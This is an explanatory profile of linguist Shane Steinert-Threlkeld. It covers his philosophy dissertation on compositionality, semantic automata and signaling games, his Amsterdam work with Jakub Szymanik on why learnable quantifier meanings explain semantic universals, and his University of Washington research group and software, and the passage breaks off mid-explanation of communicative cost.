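# Shane Steinert-Threlkeld: From Stanford Philosophy to University of Washington Linguistics

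## How did a doctorate in philosophy lead to computational work on meaning?

Shane Steinert-Threlkeld is a philosopher by training who studies meaning in language with logic, computer simulation and neural networks. He teaches computational linguistics at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle, where he is an associate professor, according to UW Linguistics' *Machine Learning* page. As an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins University, he double-majored in philosophy and mathematics and minored in computer science. Johns Hopkins had no linguistics department. According to a faculty profile by UW Linguistics (2021), an adviser there noticed his interest in language and suggested graduate work in the philosophy of language. He went to Stanford and submitted his doctoral dissertation in June 2017. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Logic, Language and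 Computation in Amsterdam. UW Linguistics' *Faculty* page also lists time at Google's Research and Machine Intelligence division. He joined UW in September 2019, according to UW Linguistics' *Newsletter* (2020).

Steinert-Threlkeld had already turned to computing in the dissertation, *Communication and Computation* (2017), which took up compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts and the way those parts combine determine the meaning of the whole. The usual argument for it starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never met before. They can do this if they know the words and the grammar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* explains that in a compositional language, the meaning of a sentence also cannot depend directly on earlier remarks in the conversation or on the speaker's beliefs.

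The primary adviser for Steinert-Threlkeld's dissertation, *Communication and Computation*, was Johan van Benthem, a logician who in 1986 had pioneered the study of words like "every" and "most" as small computing machines. Steinert-Threlkeld extended those machines with Thomas Icard, another adviser. Christopher Potts taught him semantics and pragmatics (what sentences mean, and what speakers do with them) in a two-quarter sequence of courses built around compositionality. He learned about signaling games, simple models of how signals acquire meaning, from Brian Skyrms. In the acknowledgements, Steinert-Threlkeld traces much of his later work to noticing that Skyrms's models explained the origin of meaning beautifully, but that the meanings in them were much poorer than those he was studying in semantics at the same time.

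### Compositionality as something speakers do

Philosophers and linguists had spent decades debating what exactly the principle of compositionality claims, whether it is true, and whether it constrains anything. Steinert-Threlkeld calls these status questions. In a typical argument, "unless" behaves like "or" in "Every student will succeed unless they goof off". But if it also means "or" in "No student will succeed unless they work hard", that sentence means that no student will succeed or work hard, which is wrong. So "unless" seems to change its meaning with its surroundings, and compositionality seems to fail. In 2009 Sarah-Jane Leslie removed the counterexample by proposing a single, more complicated meaning for "unless" that fits both sentences. Steinert-Threlkeld observes that semanticists regularly respond this way, revising their view of what meanings are before they give up the principle.

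He concluded that some version of compositionality was here to stay and that it was time to ask other questions about it. (Van Benthem told him that he and others had joked in the early 1990s about a moratorium on the subject. Van Benthem later put its length at 25 years from 1990, so it had just ended.) Steinert-Threlkeld proposed treating compositionality as an ability that people use to produce and interpret sentences, rather than as a property of an abstract system of symbols. One can then ask where the ability came from, what it does in a conversation and how much work it takes.

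In his dissertation, Steinert-Threlkeld asked three questions about compositionality, at the levels of the species, the individual speaker and the small conversation. He first asked why human languages are compositional at all. He simulated agents learning to signal and found that compositional signals are easier to learn once there is enough to talk about. He then asked whether combining meanings makes a sentence harder for a speaker to check, and used the theory of computing machines to prove that, in one important respect, it does not. Finally, he used logic and formal semantics to study how compositional meanings fit into a theory of communication.

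His case study for conversation was expressivism about words like "might" and "must". On this view, a speaker who says "It might rain" is inviting hearers to share some feature of the speaker's state of mind, not stating a fact. Steinert-Threlkeld argued that this feature must not be an either-or one, because an either-or feature cannot coordinate speaker and hearers in this way. Seth Yalcin's theory, the best developed of this kind, breaks this rule. Suppose Ann knows only that Jack went to Alaska or to Hawaii. She can properly say "Either Jack went to Alaska or he must have gone to Hawaii", though she could assert neither half alone. But on Yalcin's theory, the whole sentence is accepted only where one of its halves is. Steinert-Threlkeld's replacement grew out of joint papers with Peter Hawke on "might". It defines when a body of information makes a sentence assertable, and comes with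 a proof that no sentence of its formal language expresses an either-or feature.

### Checking a sentence with a machine

The part of the dissertation on individual speakers is about quantifiers, the meanings of words or phrases such as "every", "most" or "at least three". Semanticists treat a quantifier as a relation between two sets. For example, "Every A is B" is true when the set of As lies inside the set of Bs. This definition specifies when the sentence is true, but not how someone would find out whether it is.

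Van Benthem's semantic automata fill the gap. An automaton is an idealised machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time, changes state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it stops. To check "every A is B", go through the As in any order and write 1 for each A that is a B and 0 for each A that is not. Two states are enough:

| Current state | Next symbol is 1 | Next symbol is 0 |
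|---|---|---|
| True so far (start here) | Stay | Move to "false" |
| False | Stay | Stay |

If three students all attended class, the string is 111, the machine never leaves its starting state, and "every student attended" comes out true. If the third of four students was absent, the string is 1101. The 0 sends the machine into the "false" state, where it stays after reading the last 1.

"At least three" needs four states, because the machine has to count to three. No fixed number of states is enough for "most", because the 1s may outnumber the 0s by any margin. "Most" needs a pushdown automaton, a machine that also has a stack for memory. The machine stores symbols on the stack and cancels a 1 against a 0 whenever the two meet.

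There is some evidence that the difference affects how people process these expressions. Steinert-Threlkeld reviews a 2005 brain-imaging study by Corey McMillan and colleagues in which twelve English speakers judged 120 sentences against pictures. Brain regions associated with working memory became active for "less than half", "an odd number of" and "an even number of", but not for "all", "some" and "at least 3". Jakub Szymanik pointed out in 2007, though, that the theory doesn't group the odd and even expressions with "less than half", since a two-state machine with no stack can tell odd from even. Szymanik and Marcin Zajenkowski later found that people responded fastest to "all" and "some", followed by "an even number of", "at least 8" and finally "most". That ordering suggests that the size of the machine may matter as well as its type.

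All of this concerned sentences with one quantifier. In "Iterating Semantic Automata" (2013), Steinert-Threlkeld and Icard turned to sentences with two, such as "Every student takes at least three classes". They encode each student as a block of symbols, with a 1 for each class the student takes and a 0 for each class the student doesn't, and end each block with a separator. With three students and four classes, the string might be 1111|1011|1101|. A copy of the "at least three" machine reads each block, and when it reaches the separator, its result counts as a single 1 or 0 for the "every" machine. Here every block contains at least three 1s, so the "every" machine in effect reads 111 and the sentence is true.

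Steinert-Threlkeld's dissertation shows how to build the combined machine and how many states it needs. If the outer machine has *m* states and the inner one *n*, then *m* × (*n* + 1) states are always enough, and some pairs need all of them. The example above takes ten. If neither quantifier needs a stack, their combination doesn't need one either, so composition does not move the task into a harder class. A corresponding result covers "most" and its relatives, provided that their pushdown machines never have more than one possible move.

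Composition does multiply the states, however, and if reaction times track the size of the machine, it should lengthen them in a way the classification doesn't capture. But state counts don't explain a preliminary experiment Steinert-Threlkeld cites, in which "some … every" sentences demanded more working memory than "every … some" sentences, since his construction gives both machines six states. He grants that the theory needs stronger principles linking automata to human performance before it can predict such a result.

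The machines were also useful in pure logic. Some sentences with two noun phrases, such as "Different students answered different questions", cannot be analyzed as one quantifier applied to another. Van Benthem had named the line between these sentences and those that can be analyzed this way the Frege Boundary, but nobody knew whether an algorithm could always tell on which side a sentence falls. Steinert-Threlkeld proved that an algorithm can do this for every sentence that a finite-state machine or a choice-free pushdown machine can check.

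### Learning to say "not"

Steinert-Threlkeld studied the question about the species using the signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who sees only the signal, picks an act. If the act suits the state, both get a reward. With two states, two signals and two acts, there are two arrangements that always earn the reward. The meaning of a signal is conventional in the sense that only habit favours one arrangement over the other.

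Skyrms and others asked how agents with no foresight could arrive at such an arrangement. The learning rule in "Compositional Signaling in a Complex World" (2016), which became a chapter of the dissertation, is about as simple as learning gets. The sender keeps an urn for each state, filled with balls that bear the names of signals. The receiver keeps an urn for each signal, filled with balls that name acts. Each urn starts with one ball of every kind. In each round both players draw at random and do what the ball says, so that

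probability of sending *m* in state *s* = balls marked *m* in urn *s* ÷ all balls in urn *s*

and likewise for the receiver. After a success each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn. After a failure nothing changes. In the two-state game the players succeed about 90 per cent of the time after 300 rounds, and mathematicians have proved that they end up with a perfect system. With more states they can get stuck in a partial one.

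None of these signals has parts, so at best such models explain where single words come from. Steinert-Threlkeld added the smallest piece of grammar he could, a prefix that means "not". He motivates it with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A vervet that sees a companion flee up a tree from a leopard that is not there could use a call for "no leopard", and "not" plus the existing leopard call would do. (On actual monkey calls he published a critical commentary in 2016 on the attempt to analyse them with linguists' methods, and later a paper with Philippe Schlenker and Emmanuel Chemla.)

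In the negation game there are 2*n* states but only *n* basic signals. Every state has an opposite, no state is its own opposite, and no two states share one. On receiving "not *m*", the receiver draws an act from the urn for *m* and performs the opposite act. That makes the signal compositional in a real if minimal sense, because the response to the whole depends on the response to its part. Steinert-Threlkeld compared these players with others who had 2*n* unrelated signals, running 100 trials of 10,000 rounds for each size of world. The average success rates were:

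| Number of states | Unrelated signals | Signals with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.914 | 0.851 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 0.816 |
| 8 | 0.819 | 0.786 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.746 |
| 12 | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| 14 | 0.617 | 0.661 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.605 |

With four, six or eight states, the compositional players did significantly worse. At ten and twelve there was no reliable difference, and at fourteen and sixteen they did significantly better. All the players did worse as the number of states grew, but those with "not" declined more slowly. Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that this may be why compositional signals are rare among animals, because a species with only three predators to report would gain little from grammar.

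The result identifies an advantage, but Steinert-Threlkeld says openly that it doesn't explain how compositional signals gradually arose. He also chose a fairly low number of rounds so that differences in learning speed would show, so the table doesn't separate how fast the players learn from how well they would eventually do. The biggest limitation is that the players with "not" are given its meaning and don't have to learn it.

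He partly removed that last assumption. Suppose the players already have working signals for half the states and then encounter a new prefix. The receiver may ignore it, treat it as a fresh signal for one fixed act, or read it as "not". Steinert-Threlkeld proved that a receiver using urn learning settles on "not" with probability 1, so long as the old signals already cover the fixed act. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, the receiver's probability of reading the prefix as "not" rose above 0.99 in that case and reached between 0.67 and 0.92 otherwise. But the receiver only has to choose negation from three given options, which is much easier than inventing it.

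Other models have the reverse problem. In Jeffrey Barrett's model, two senders each contribute one signal, and the receiver can find the state by combining them. Michael Franke objected that the receiver may just have learned four separate signals, each two symbols long. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) lists Steinert-Threlkeld's 2016 paper, with work by Franke and Travis LaCroix, among those that question whether the standard games produce truly compositional communication. LaCroix argues that when agents replace or forget some messages, other messages lose information too, which should not happen if the receiver interpreted each part on its own.

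### From urns to neural networks

Urns could not take the project much further, because a player needs a separate urn for every state or signal, and a language with a real grammar has unlimited signals. At the end of the signaling chapter, Steinert-Threlkeld proposed replacing the urns with recurrent neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, and a recurrent one processes a sequence item by item. (A language model is a neural network trained to predict words in text.) The sender would turn a piece of information into a string of signals of any length, and the receiver would try to reconstruct the information from the string. The information could be a picture instead of a proposition, in which case the question becomes what sort of caption best lets someone redraw it.

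He followed up the question in "Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality", published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2020. He had already drawn the contrast behind "non-trivial" in his dissertation, where he complained that in Barrett's games putting two signals together amounts to "and", while natural languages have many words like "not" that do something else to their neighbours. In July 2020, Nur Lan, Chemla and Steinert-Threlkeld presented "On the Emergence of Discrete and Compositional Signals" at the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They asked whether neural agents come to use separate, word-like signals at all, and whether those signals combine. The first question did not arise for the urn players, who began with a fixed stock of distinct signals.

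By then he had also used neural networks in learning experiments on quantifiers with Szymanik. They had met in the summer of 2012, and Steinert-Threlkeld joined him in Amsterdam after Stanford.

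## What did the work with Jakub Szymanik in Amsterdam show?

From 2017 to 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld was at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), which also reprinted his dissertation. He and Szymanik had already written papers together, and the European Research Council funded their new work through a grant for the project "Cognitive Semantics and Quantities" (CoSaQ). Iris van de Pol, also at the institute, studied the complexity of quantifiers with them. Fausto Carcassi, then in Edinburgh, simulated language change with them. Sonia Ramotowska, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on quantifiers at Amsterdam, ran experiments on human learners with Szymanik. Milica Denić studied indefinite pronouns such as "someone" with Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik.

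Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik wanted to explain semantic universals, the properties of meaning that all or nearly all human languages share. Their main proposal was that languages have words for certain meanings because those meanings are easier to learn.

### Meanings that languages leave out

If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many Amsterdammers ride a bike to work. The inference is reversed with "few", so if few Amsterdammers ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. A quantifier is monotone if a true sentence with it always stays true when the quantifier's second set grows (here, from heavy-bike riders to bike riders), or always stays true when that set shrinks. "An even number of" is not monotone, because each additional cyclist changes whether the sentence is true.

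In 1981 Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed that all simple determiners, words like "every", "some" and "few" that combine with a noun, have monotone meanings or meanings that join two monotone ones with "and". The second option covers "exactly three", which means "at least three and at most three", and may also be needed for the Polish word "kilka", usually glossed as "between three and nine". Their proposal implies that no language has a simple determiner meaning "an even number of", which English expresses with a phrase.

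A common explanation of semantic universals is that they help children learn by narrowing the search for meanings. A child who never considers non-monotone meanings has fewer candidates to choose from. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik call this "fencing-in" in their short book *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), and they give two reasons why it falls short. The first is that the restriction may only exclude candidates that a learner would have dismissed quickly anyway. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues found something like this in a 2013 simulation of a different quantifier universal, where the restriction made learning hardly any easier. The second, more basic reason is that any restriction narrows the search, including a ban on monotone meanings. So the argument might explain why languages have some universals, but not why they have these particular ones.

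The ease of learning hypothesis is instead that meanings with the shared property are themselves easier to learn than meanings without it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik picture a heat map of all possible meanings, with the easily learned ones in warm regions and the hard ones in cold regions. If languages also tend to give single words to easily learned meanings and build phrases for the rest, the universals should lie in the warm regions.

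This can be tested, but testing it on people is difficult. They already speak a language full of monotone determiners, so they may expect a new one to be monotone too, and an experimenter can show them only a few dozen examples. A neural network starts without any exposure to language and can train on many thousands of examples.

### Teaching a network a quantifier

In *Learnability and semantic universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) gave a long short-term memory network (LSTM) much the same task as the dissertation's semantic automata, except that the network had to learn the rule from examples. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network that learns what to keep and what to discard as it processes a sequence.

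The network receives each object as six digits. The first four show whether it is an A and a B, an A only, a B only, or neither. The last two identify which of two unfamiliar quantifiers the sentence uses. If the As are dots and the Bs are red things, a red dot might be 1 0 0 0 0 1 and a blue dot 0 1 0 0 0 1. After the last object, the network gives a probability that the sentence is true, and training makes the correct answer more probable next time.

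For each experiment on monotonicity, a program generated 100,000 random examples with up to 20 objects each. It then discarded some so that true and false cases were equally common for both quantifiers, since otherwise a network could do well by always guessing the more common answer. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained the network on 70 per cent of the remaining examples and tested it on the rest. They ran 30 trials of each experiment and recorded when the network's accuracy on the test set rose above 95 per cent and stayed there.

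In the first experiment, the networks learned "at least 4" alongside "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone because it is true of small and large numbers but false of those in between. In the second, "at most 3" replaced "at least 4". The networks could learn all three meanings, but in each experiment they reliably reached the threshold sooner for the monotone one. The probability of such a consistent gap arising by chance was below one in a billion in both experiments.

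Two more experiments tested quantity, the universal that the truth of a sentence with a simple determiner depends only on how many objects fall into each group, not on which objects they are or how they are arranged. The networks learned "at least 3" sooner than "the first 3". A referee wondered whether this was only because LSTMs tend to forget the start of a long sequence. So Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik tried "the last 3", which requires less memory, and the networks still learned "at least 3" sooner.

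The results were encouraging, but they came from very few quantifiers. "At least 6 or at most 2" differs from "at least 4" in monotonicity, but it also has two cut-off points instead of one, and that might be the real source of the difficulty. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik said they wanted to train on a much wider range of quantifiers but could not yet do so for technical reasons.

### Colors and verbs

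The first extensions applied the argument to other kinds of words. Color terms seem to be convex, meaning that if two shades both count as green, so does every shade on the straight line between them. The line is drawn in a standard color space, where distance matches how different two colors look to people. For *Ease of Learning Explains Semantic Universals* (2020), Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik generated many artificial vocabularies that each divide this space into seven color categories. They scored each category by the fraction it fills of the smallest convex region around it, so a category of 60 shades in a region of 80 would score 0.75. They then trained networks to sort individual shades into the categories. After the same amount of training, the networks were more accurate on the more convex vocabularies, and convexity predicted accuracy better than other simple geometric properties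 did.

In "An Explanation of the Veridical Uniformity Universal" (2020), Steinert-Threlkeld studied verbs that combine with both statements and questions. In both uses, "know" implies that the person is right. If Shane knows that Jakub climbs well, Jakub climbs well, and if Shane knows who the better climber is, Shane has the right answer. "Be certain" implies this in neither use. The proposed universal is that no such verb implies it in only one use.

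He invented two verbs that break the rule. "Knopinion" means "know" before a question but "have an opinion" before a statement. "Wondows" means "be uncertain" before a question but "know" before a statement. The networks learned "know" and "be certain" more accurately than the two invented verbs, with no difference within either pair. Quantifiers, colors and attitude verbs have little in common, so the fact that one explanation covers all three is some evidence for it.

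### A scale instead of pairs

Testing many quantifiers at once required a way to say how monotone each one is. The measure starts from a quantifier's smallest monotone extension, which one gets by adding just enough true cases to make the quantifier monotone. For upward monotonicity, the extension is true of a situation whenever the original is true of it or of some version of it with a smaller second set. Suppose that only the number of As that are Bs matters, and that it runs from 0 to 7:

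| Number of As that are Bs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Between 3 and 5 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Its extension | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An even number | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Its extension | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

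The degree of monotonicity is the share of uncertainty about the quantifier that disappears once one knows the truth value of its extension:

degree = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) ÷ uncertainty before

Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. "At least 3" is its own extension, so knowing whether the extension is true leaves no uncertainty, and the degree is 1. If the eight numbers are equally likely, "between 3 and 5" is true in three cases out of eight, which gives an uncertainty of 0.954 bits. When its extension is false, "between 3 and 5" must be false too, so no uncertainty remains. The extension is true in five cases out of eight, and "between 3 and 5" is true in three of those five, which leaves 0.971 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 5/8 × 0.971 = 0.607 bits, and the degree is (0.954 − 0.607) ÷ 0.954, or about 0.36. The extension of "an even number"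 is true everywhere, so it provides no information and the degree is 0.

The scores depend on how likely the situations are. Over all situations of one fixed size, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report 1 for "some", 0.7517 for "between 3 and 5" and 0.001 for "an even number of". Earlier in their book they give 0.7517 for "some", which must be a slip, since every upward monotone quantifier scores 1 by definition. "At most 3" would score 0 on this version, because its extension is also true everywhere. A mirror-image version, which uses larger second sets instead of smaller ones, gives it 1. Researchers can take the higher of the two scores or their average.

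Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld used this measure to run the larger test in "Quantifiers that are more monotone are easier to learn" (2025). They generated a wide range of quantifiers from a grammar of mathematical formulas and trained networks on each one. They measured difficulty by adding up the network's error over a fixed period of training, so a quickly learned quantifier gets a low total. The more monotone quantifiers tended to have lower totals. This largely answers the worry about unrepresentative pairs, though some other property that the more monotone quantifiers share could still explain the correlation.

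Experiments with people have mostly given similar results. In a large study published in 2026, Ramotowska, Leendert van Maanen and Szymanik taught adults an invented determiner, "gleeb". Those for whom it meant "at least 3" learned it better than those for whom it meant "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". Many participants tried to match "gleeb" with a word they knew, as critics of such experiments would expect. But people who matched it with the wrong word also learned it better when its meaning satisfied universals.

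### The universal that gave no advantage

Conservativity, perhaps the most widely discussed of the quantifier universals, is the awkward case. The truth of a sentence with a conservative determiner depends only on the things the determiner's noun names. "Every student passed" means the same as "Every student is a student who passed", so people who are not students don't matter. "Not all" is conservative too. "Not only" would not be, if it were a determiner, because "Not only students passed" depends on whether anyone else passed.

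Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found no difference in how quickly the networks learned "not all" and "not only". They also found no difference between "most" and an invented quantifier that is true when there are more As than Bs. They had expected both results. "Not all" is true when at least one object is an A but not a B, and "not only" is true when at least one is a B but not an A. The input treats As and Bs alike, so to the network these are the same pattern with different labels.

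They reply that conservativity may not be a fact about words. On one family of theories, a determiner could have a non-conservative meaning, but the way grammar assembles the sentence would make it equivalent to one with a conservative determiner. On another, determiners restrict attention to the things the noun names. Either way, ease of learning would have nothing to explain. But a hypothesis becomes hard to refute when its defenders set aside its failures as belonging to another subject, so this reply needs support from elsewhere, and there is some.

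In 2013 Tim Hunter and Jeffrey Lidz reported that children learned "gleeb" more easily when it meant "not all" than when it had the non-conservative meaning "not only". Spenader and Villiers, in *Are conservative quantifiers easier to learn?*, could not reproduce the advantage in four experiments. Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou, in *Unlearnability of non-conservative quantifiers*, then used sentences in which the new word could only be a determiner, and adults had far more trouble with the non-conservative meaning. Ramotowska and colleagues also found a difference with the frame "gleeb of the circles are red", though Ramotowska had found none in an earlier experiment without "of the". If the difficulty depends on the construction, it probably doesn't come from the meaning alone. This fits Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's reply quite well, although a few participants did learn the non-conservative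 "gleeb".

### Easy to learn, or just simple?

On the project's website in 2019, Szymanik raised two questions about the learning results. One was whether learnability is the fundamental explanation of the universals, since complexity might explain them instead. For example, "at least 6 or at most 2" looks more complicated than "at least 4".

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik at first answered that nobody had a precise enough notion of complexity for a comparison. "Exactly 3" can be defined as "at least 3 and at most 3", but "at least 3" can equally be defined as "exactly 3 or more than 3", so which is simpler depends on which one starts from. Van de Pol, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019) took up the comparison in *Complexity and learnability in the explanation of semantic universals of quantifiers*. By 2023, van de Pol and colleagues had generated tens of thousands of quantifiers from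 a small logical language and found the shortest formula for each. Quantifiers that satisfied monotonicity, quantity or conservativity had shorter formulas on average.

That is a serious rival, and Steinert-Threlkeld helped produce the evidence for it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) respond in *Cognitive Thermometers* with a new analysis of the 2025 learning data. They find that ease of learning predicts a quantifier's degree of monotonicity much better than formula length does. Adding ease of learning to a prediction based on length improves it a good deal, but adding length to a prediction based on ease of learning improves it very little. They give no coefficients, so readers can't judge the size of the difference.

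They also use numbers to support the old point that a meaning that is simple in one logical language may not be simple in another. A language with nine operators can express each of 65,536 yes-or-no categories in at most eight symbols. With only "or" and "not", some of those categories take up to 35. It is also hard to infer the right language from human behavior. In simulations by Carcassi and Szymanik, learning data revealed the true set of operators in well under one per cent of experiments.

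Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conclude that learning is the better tool because it "commits to no such thing" as a prior choice of language or encoding. This seems too strong. Their own networks needed an encoding, and it treated As and Bs alike, which is part of why conservativity made no difference. The quantifiers in the 2025 study also came from a grammar with the same basic operations as van de Pol and colleagues used, so the meanings the networks tried to learn still depended on a choice of logical language. Their more modest claim, that networks need fewer subject-specific assumptions, is easier to accept.

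### From one learner to a language

Szymanik also asked how ease of learning would shape a language over time, which linguists call the problem of linkage. The experiments show what one learner finds easy, but a universal is a fact about whole languages.

Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *The emergence of monotone quantifiers via iterated learning*, approached it with a model that works like the game of telephone. They developed the model further in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning* (2021). Each generation has ten small neural networks. A network in the first generation starts with a random quantifier and judges whether it is true in a limited number of situations. A network in the next generation learns from those judgments and generalizes in its own way to the situations they don't cover. Its judgments are then used to train its successor, and the process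 continues for 300 generations.

Random quantifiers are rarely close to monotone, but under many settings of the model the average degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1. The result depends on the settings, particularly on how many situations each learner sees. Still, the model shows that a mild preference in individual learners can build up into a strong regularity.

In their book, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe most of their results as "how-possibly" explanations, which identify something that could produce a universal without establishing that it did so in human history. Monotonicity now has three such explanations: individual learning, transmission between generations, and a separate hypothesis about efficient communication. The first two may not be distinct. Mathematicians can prove that transmission merely reveals the initial preferences of some idealized learners and amplifies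 those of others, but no such result exists for neural networks. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose removing each candidate cause from a model in turn, with the others left in place, to see which ones a universal needs.

### Does the ordering belong to the meanings?

Every learner has inductive biases, tendencies to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data, so the heat map might reflect the biases of LSTMs rather than how learnable the quantifiers are in general. In 2019, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conceded that their networks did not learn as children do, because children mostly hear true sentences, while the networks needed equal numbers of true and false ones. But they thought that whatever made monotone quantifiers easy for this model would probably make them easy for others.

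They now have some evidence for that. Quantifiers have largely the same order of difficulty for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as for LSTMs. They generalize this in *Cognitive Thermometers*, which they finished in October 2026 for a volume that van Benthem and Icard are helping to edit. Their conjecture, the ease-of-learning invariance thesis, is that all sufficiently general learners share one ordering of meanings by ease of learning, and that semantic universals follow this ordering.

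The thesis is modeled on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik hope that changing the learner might similarly change how much effort learning takes without much changing which meanings are learned first.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik write that "Unqualified, the thesis is false, and instructively so". Mathematical results called no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is best at every task. Over the space of all possible patterns, including arbitrary ones, learners with different biases will find different patterns easy. So the thesis can hold only for "sufficiently natural" spaces of meanings, and they call identifying these spaces the central problem of their program.

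If a space counted as natural just because learners agreed about it, the thesis would be true by definition, so someone has to say which spaces are natural before testing the learners. Nobody has yet done so. The evidence that learners agree is also narrow, since LSTMs and transformers are both neural networks and the comparison covers only quantifiers. In 2019, Emmanuel Chemla and colleagues tested simple rules about five objects and found that adults learned monotone rules more easily than rules that were convex but not monotone, like "between 3 and 5". Baboons learned both kinds equally easily, though both species had more trouble with rules that were not convex.

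## What does the University of Washington group do, and who has worked in it?

In October 2018, while Steinert-Threlkeld was still in Amsterdam, the University of Washington's linguistics department was looking for an assistant professor. *Computational Linguistics*, a job notice by Joyce Parvi (2018), described a tenure-track post in computational semantics or pragmatics, starting the following September and requiring a doctorate in linguistics, computer science or a related field. Steinert-Threlkeld's doctorate was in philosophy, but his research for it was on automata, signaling games and formal semantics, which is close to what the department wanted. The department announced his appointment on April 30, 2019, according to UW's *Faculty and Staff* page.

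The department was expanding because demand for computational linguistics was growing. Applications to the master's program rose from 46 in 2011–12 to 233 in 2019–20, and Steinert-Threlkeld's arrival took the program's faculty from three to four, according to UW Linguistics. UW has since promoted Steinert-Threlkeld to associate professor. Emily M. Bender has directed the program since it began in 2005. It mainly prepares students for jobs in industry, though some go on to research. Chih-chan Tien, for example, became a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Chicago after the master's, according to the UChicago CompLing Lab.

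His most regular course is "Deep Processing Techniques for Natural Language Processing", which he taught every autumn from 2019 to 2024. "Deep" here refers to working out the structure and meaning of a sentence, not to deep learning. An example is deciding whether "with the telescope" in "I saw the man with the telescope" goes with "saw" or "the man". He also taught advanced statistical methods in winter 2020 and deep learning in the springs of 2021, 2022 and 2024.

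He wrote edugrad, a stripped-down version of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, so that students could see how such a library works. Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each connection would change the error. Both libraries do this by recording every arithmetic step and then working backward through the record. He has also written a program that draws the grammatical structure of sentences vaguely in the style of Piet Mondrian.

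### Comparing real languages with invented ones

Steinert-Threlkeld's research group is the Computation, Language and Meaning Band of Researchers (CLMBR). According to UW Linguistics, it had graduate and undergraduate members less than two years after he arrived. The group continued the Amsterdam approach of explaining real languages by comparing them with artificial ones.

Nathaniel Imel and Steinert-Threlkeld call this approach "unnatural language semantics". On their project page, *The Unnatural Language ToolKit (ULTK)*, they describe it as comparing natural languages with the much larger set of mathematically possible ones. That set grows very quickly as meanings are added. Even if no meaning gets more than one word, there are 15 ways to divide four meanings among words, and 115,975 ways to divide ten. Nobody can examine that many languages by hand, and until recently each study tended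 to need its own program.

Imel, Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) describe their free Python library in *The Unnatural Language ToolKit (ULTK)*. By then Imel was at New York University, while Christopher Haberland was at UW. A researcher first lists the meanings in some area of vocabulary and writes a small grammar of formulas that can define them. The software builds the formulas and finds the shortest one for each meaning. The researcher then enters the words of real languages, generates many artificial languages, and measures how the real and artificial languages compare.

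Researchers can use the same artificial languages to study different explanations. Imel and colleagues give two examples, one about how efficiently modal words such as "must" and "may" let people communicate, and one about how easily networks learn monotone quantifiers, which Haberland studied with Steinert-Threlkeld. The first worked example in the *ULTK* library is a basic signaling game, so a student can now run the model from the dissertation in a few lines of code. According to its documentation, the software is still in its early stages.

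CLMBR also shares code for training language models. Researchers can use it to set up a transformer or a recurrent network by editing a configuration file. The group's other shared projects cover modals, translation, and filtering training text for models.

### Simple enough and clear enough

Much of the research with ULTK tests the efficient communication hypothesis. The hypothesis is that languages which best balance simplicity against informativeness have expressions that satisfy semantic universals. Adding words lets speakers be more precise but makes a language more complex and harder to learn. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier used this trade-off in 2012 to explain how languages categorize relatives, and Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied a related idea to colors in 2018. Steinert-Threlkeld and his co-authors applied the trade-off to grammatical words, whose meanings are more abstract.

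Modals show how the calculation works. "You must be home by ten" states a requirement, while "You must be tired" draws a conclusion from evidence. "You may leave" gives permission, and "It may be raining" says that the evidence leaves rain open. Linguists call the difference between "must" and "may" one of force (necessity or possibility). The difference between rules and evidence is one of flavor. Two forces and two flavors give four meanings, and here are three ways a language might cover them:

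| Language | Its words | Complexity | Communicative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force only | One word for both kinds of necessity, one for both kinds of possibility | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fully specific | One word for each of the four meanings | 8 | 0 |
| Scrambled | One word for necessity by rules and possibility by evidence, one for the other two meanings | 8 | 0.5 |

A language's complexity is the total length of the shortest definitions of its words. Suppose definitions can use four basic terms, "necessity", "possibility", "rules" and "evidence", joined by "and" and "or", and that only the basic terms count toward length. The first language needs one term for each of its two words, so it scores 2. Each of the second language's four words needs a force and a flavor, so it scores 4 × 2 = 8. The scrambled language also scores 8, because each of its two words needs a four-term definition like "(necessity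 and rules) or (possibility and evidence)".

Communicative cost is how often the hearer fails to recover what the speaker meant:

cost = 1 − average probability that the hearer picks the intended meaning

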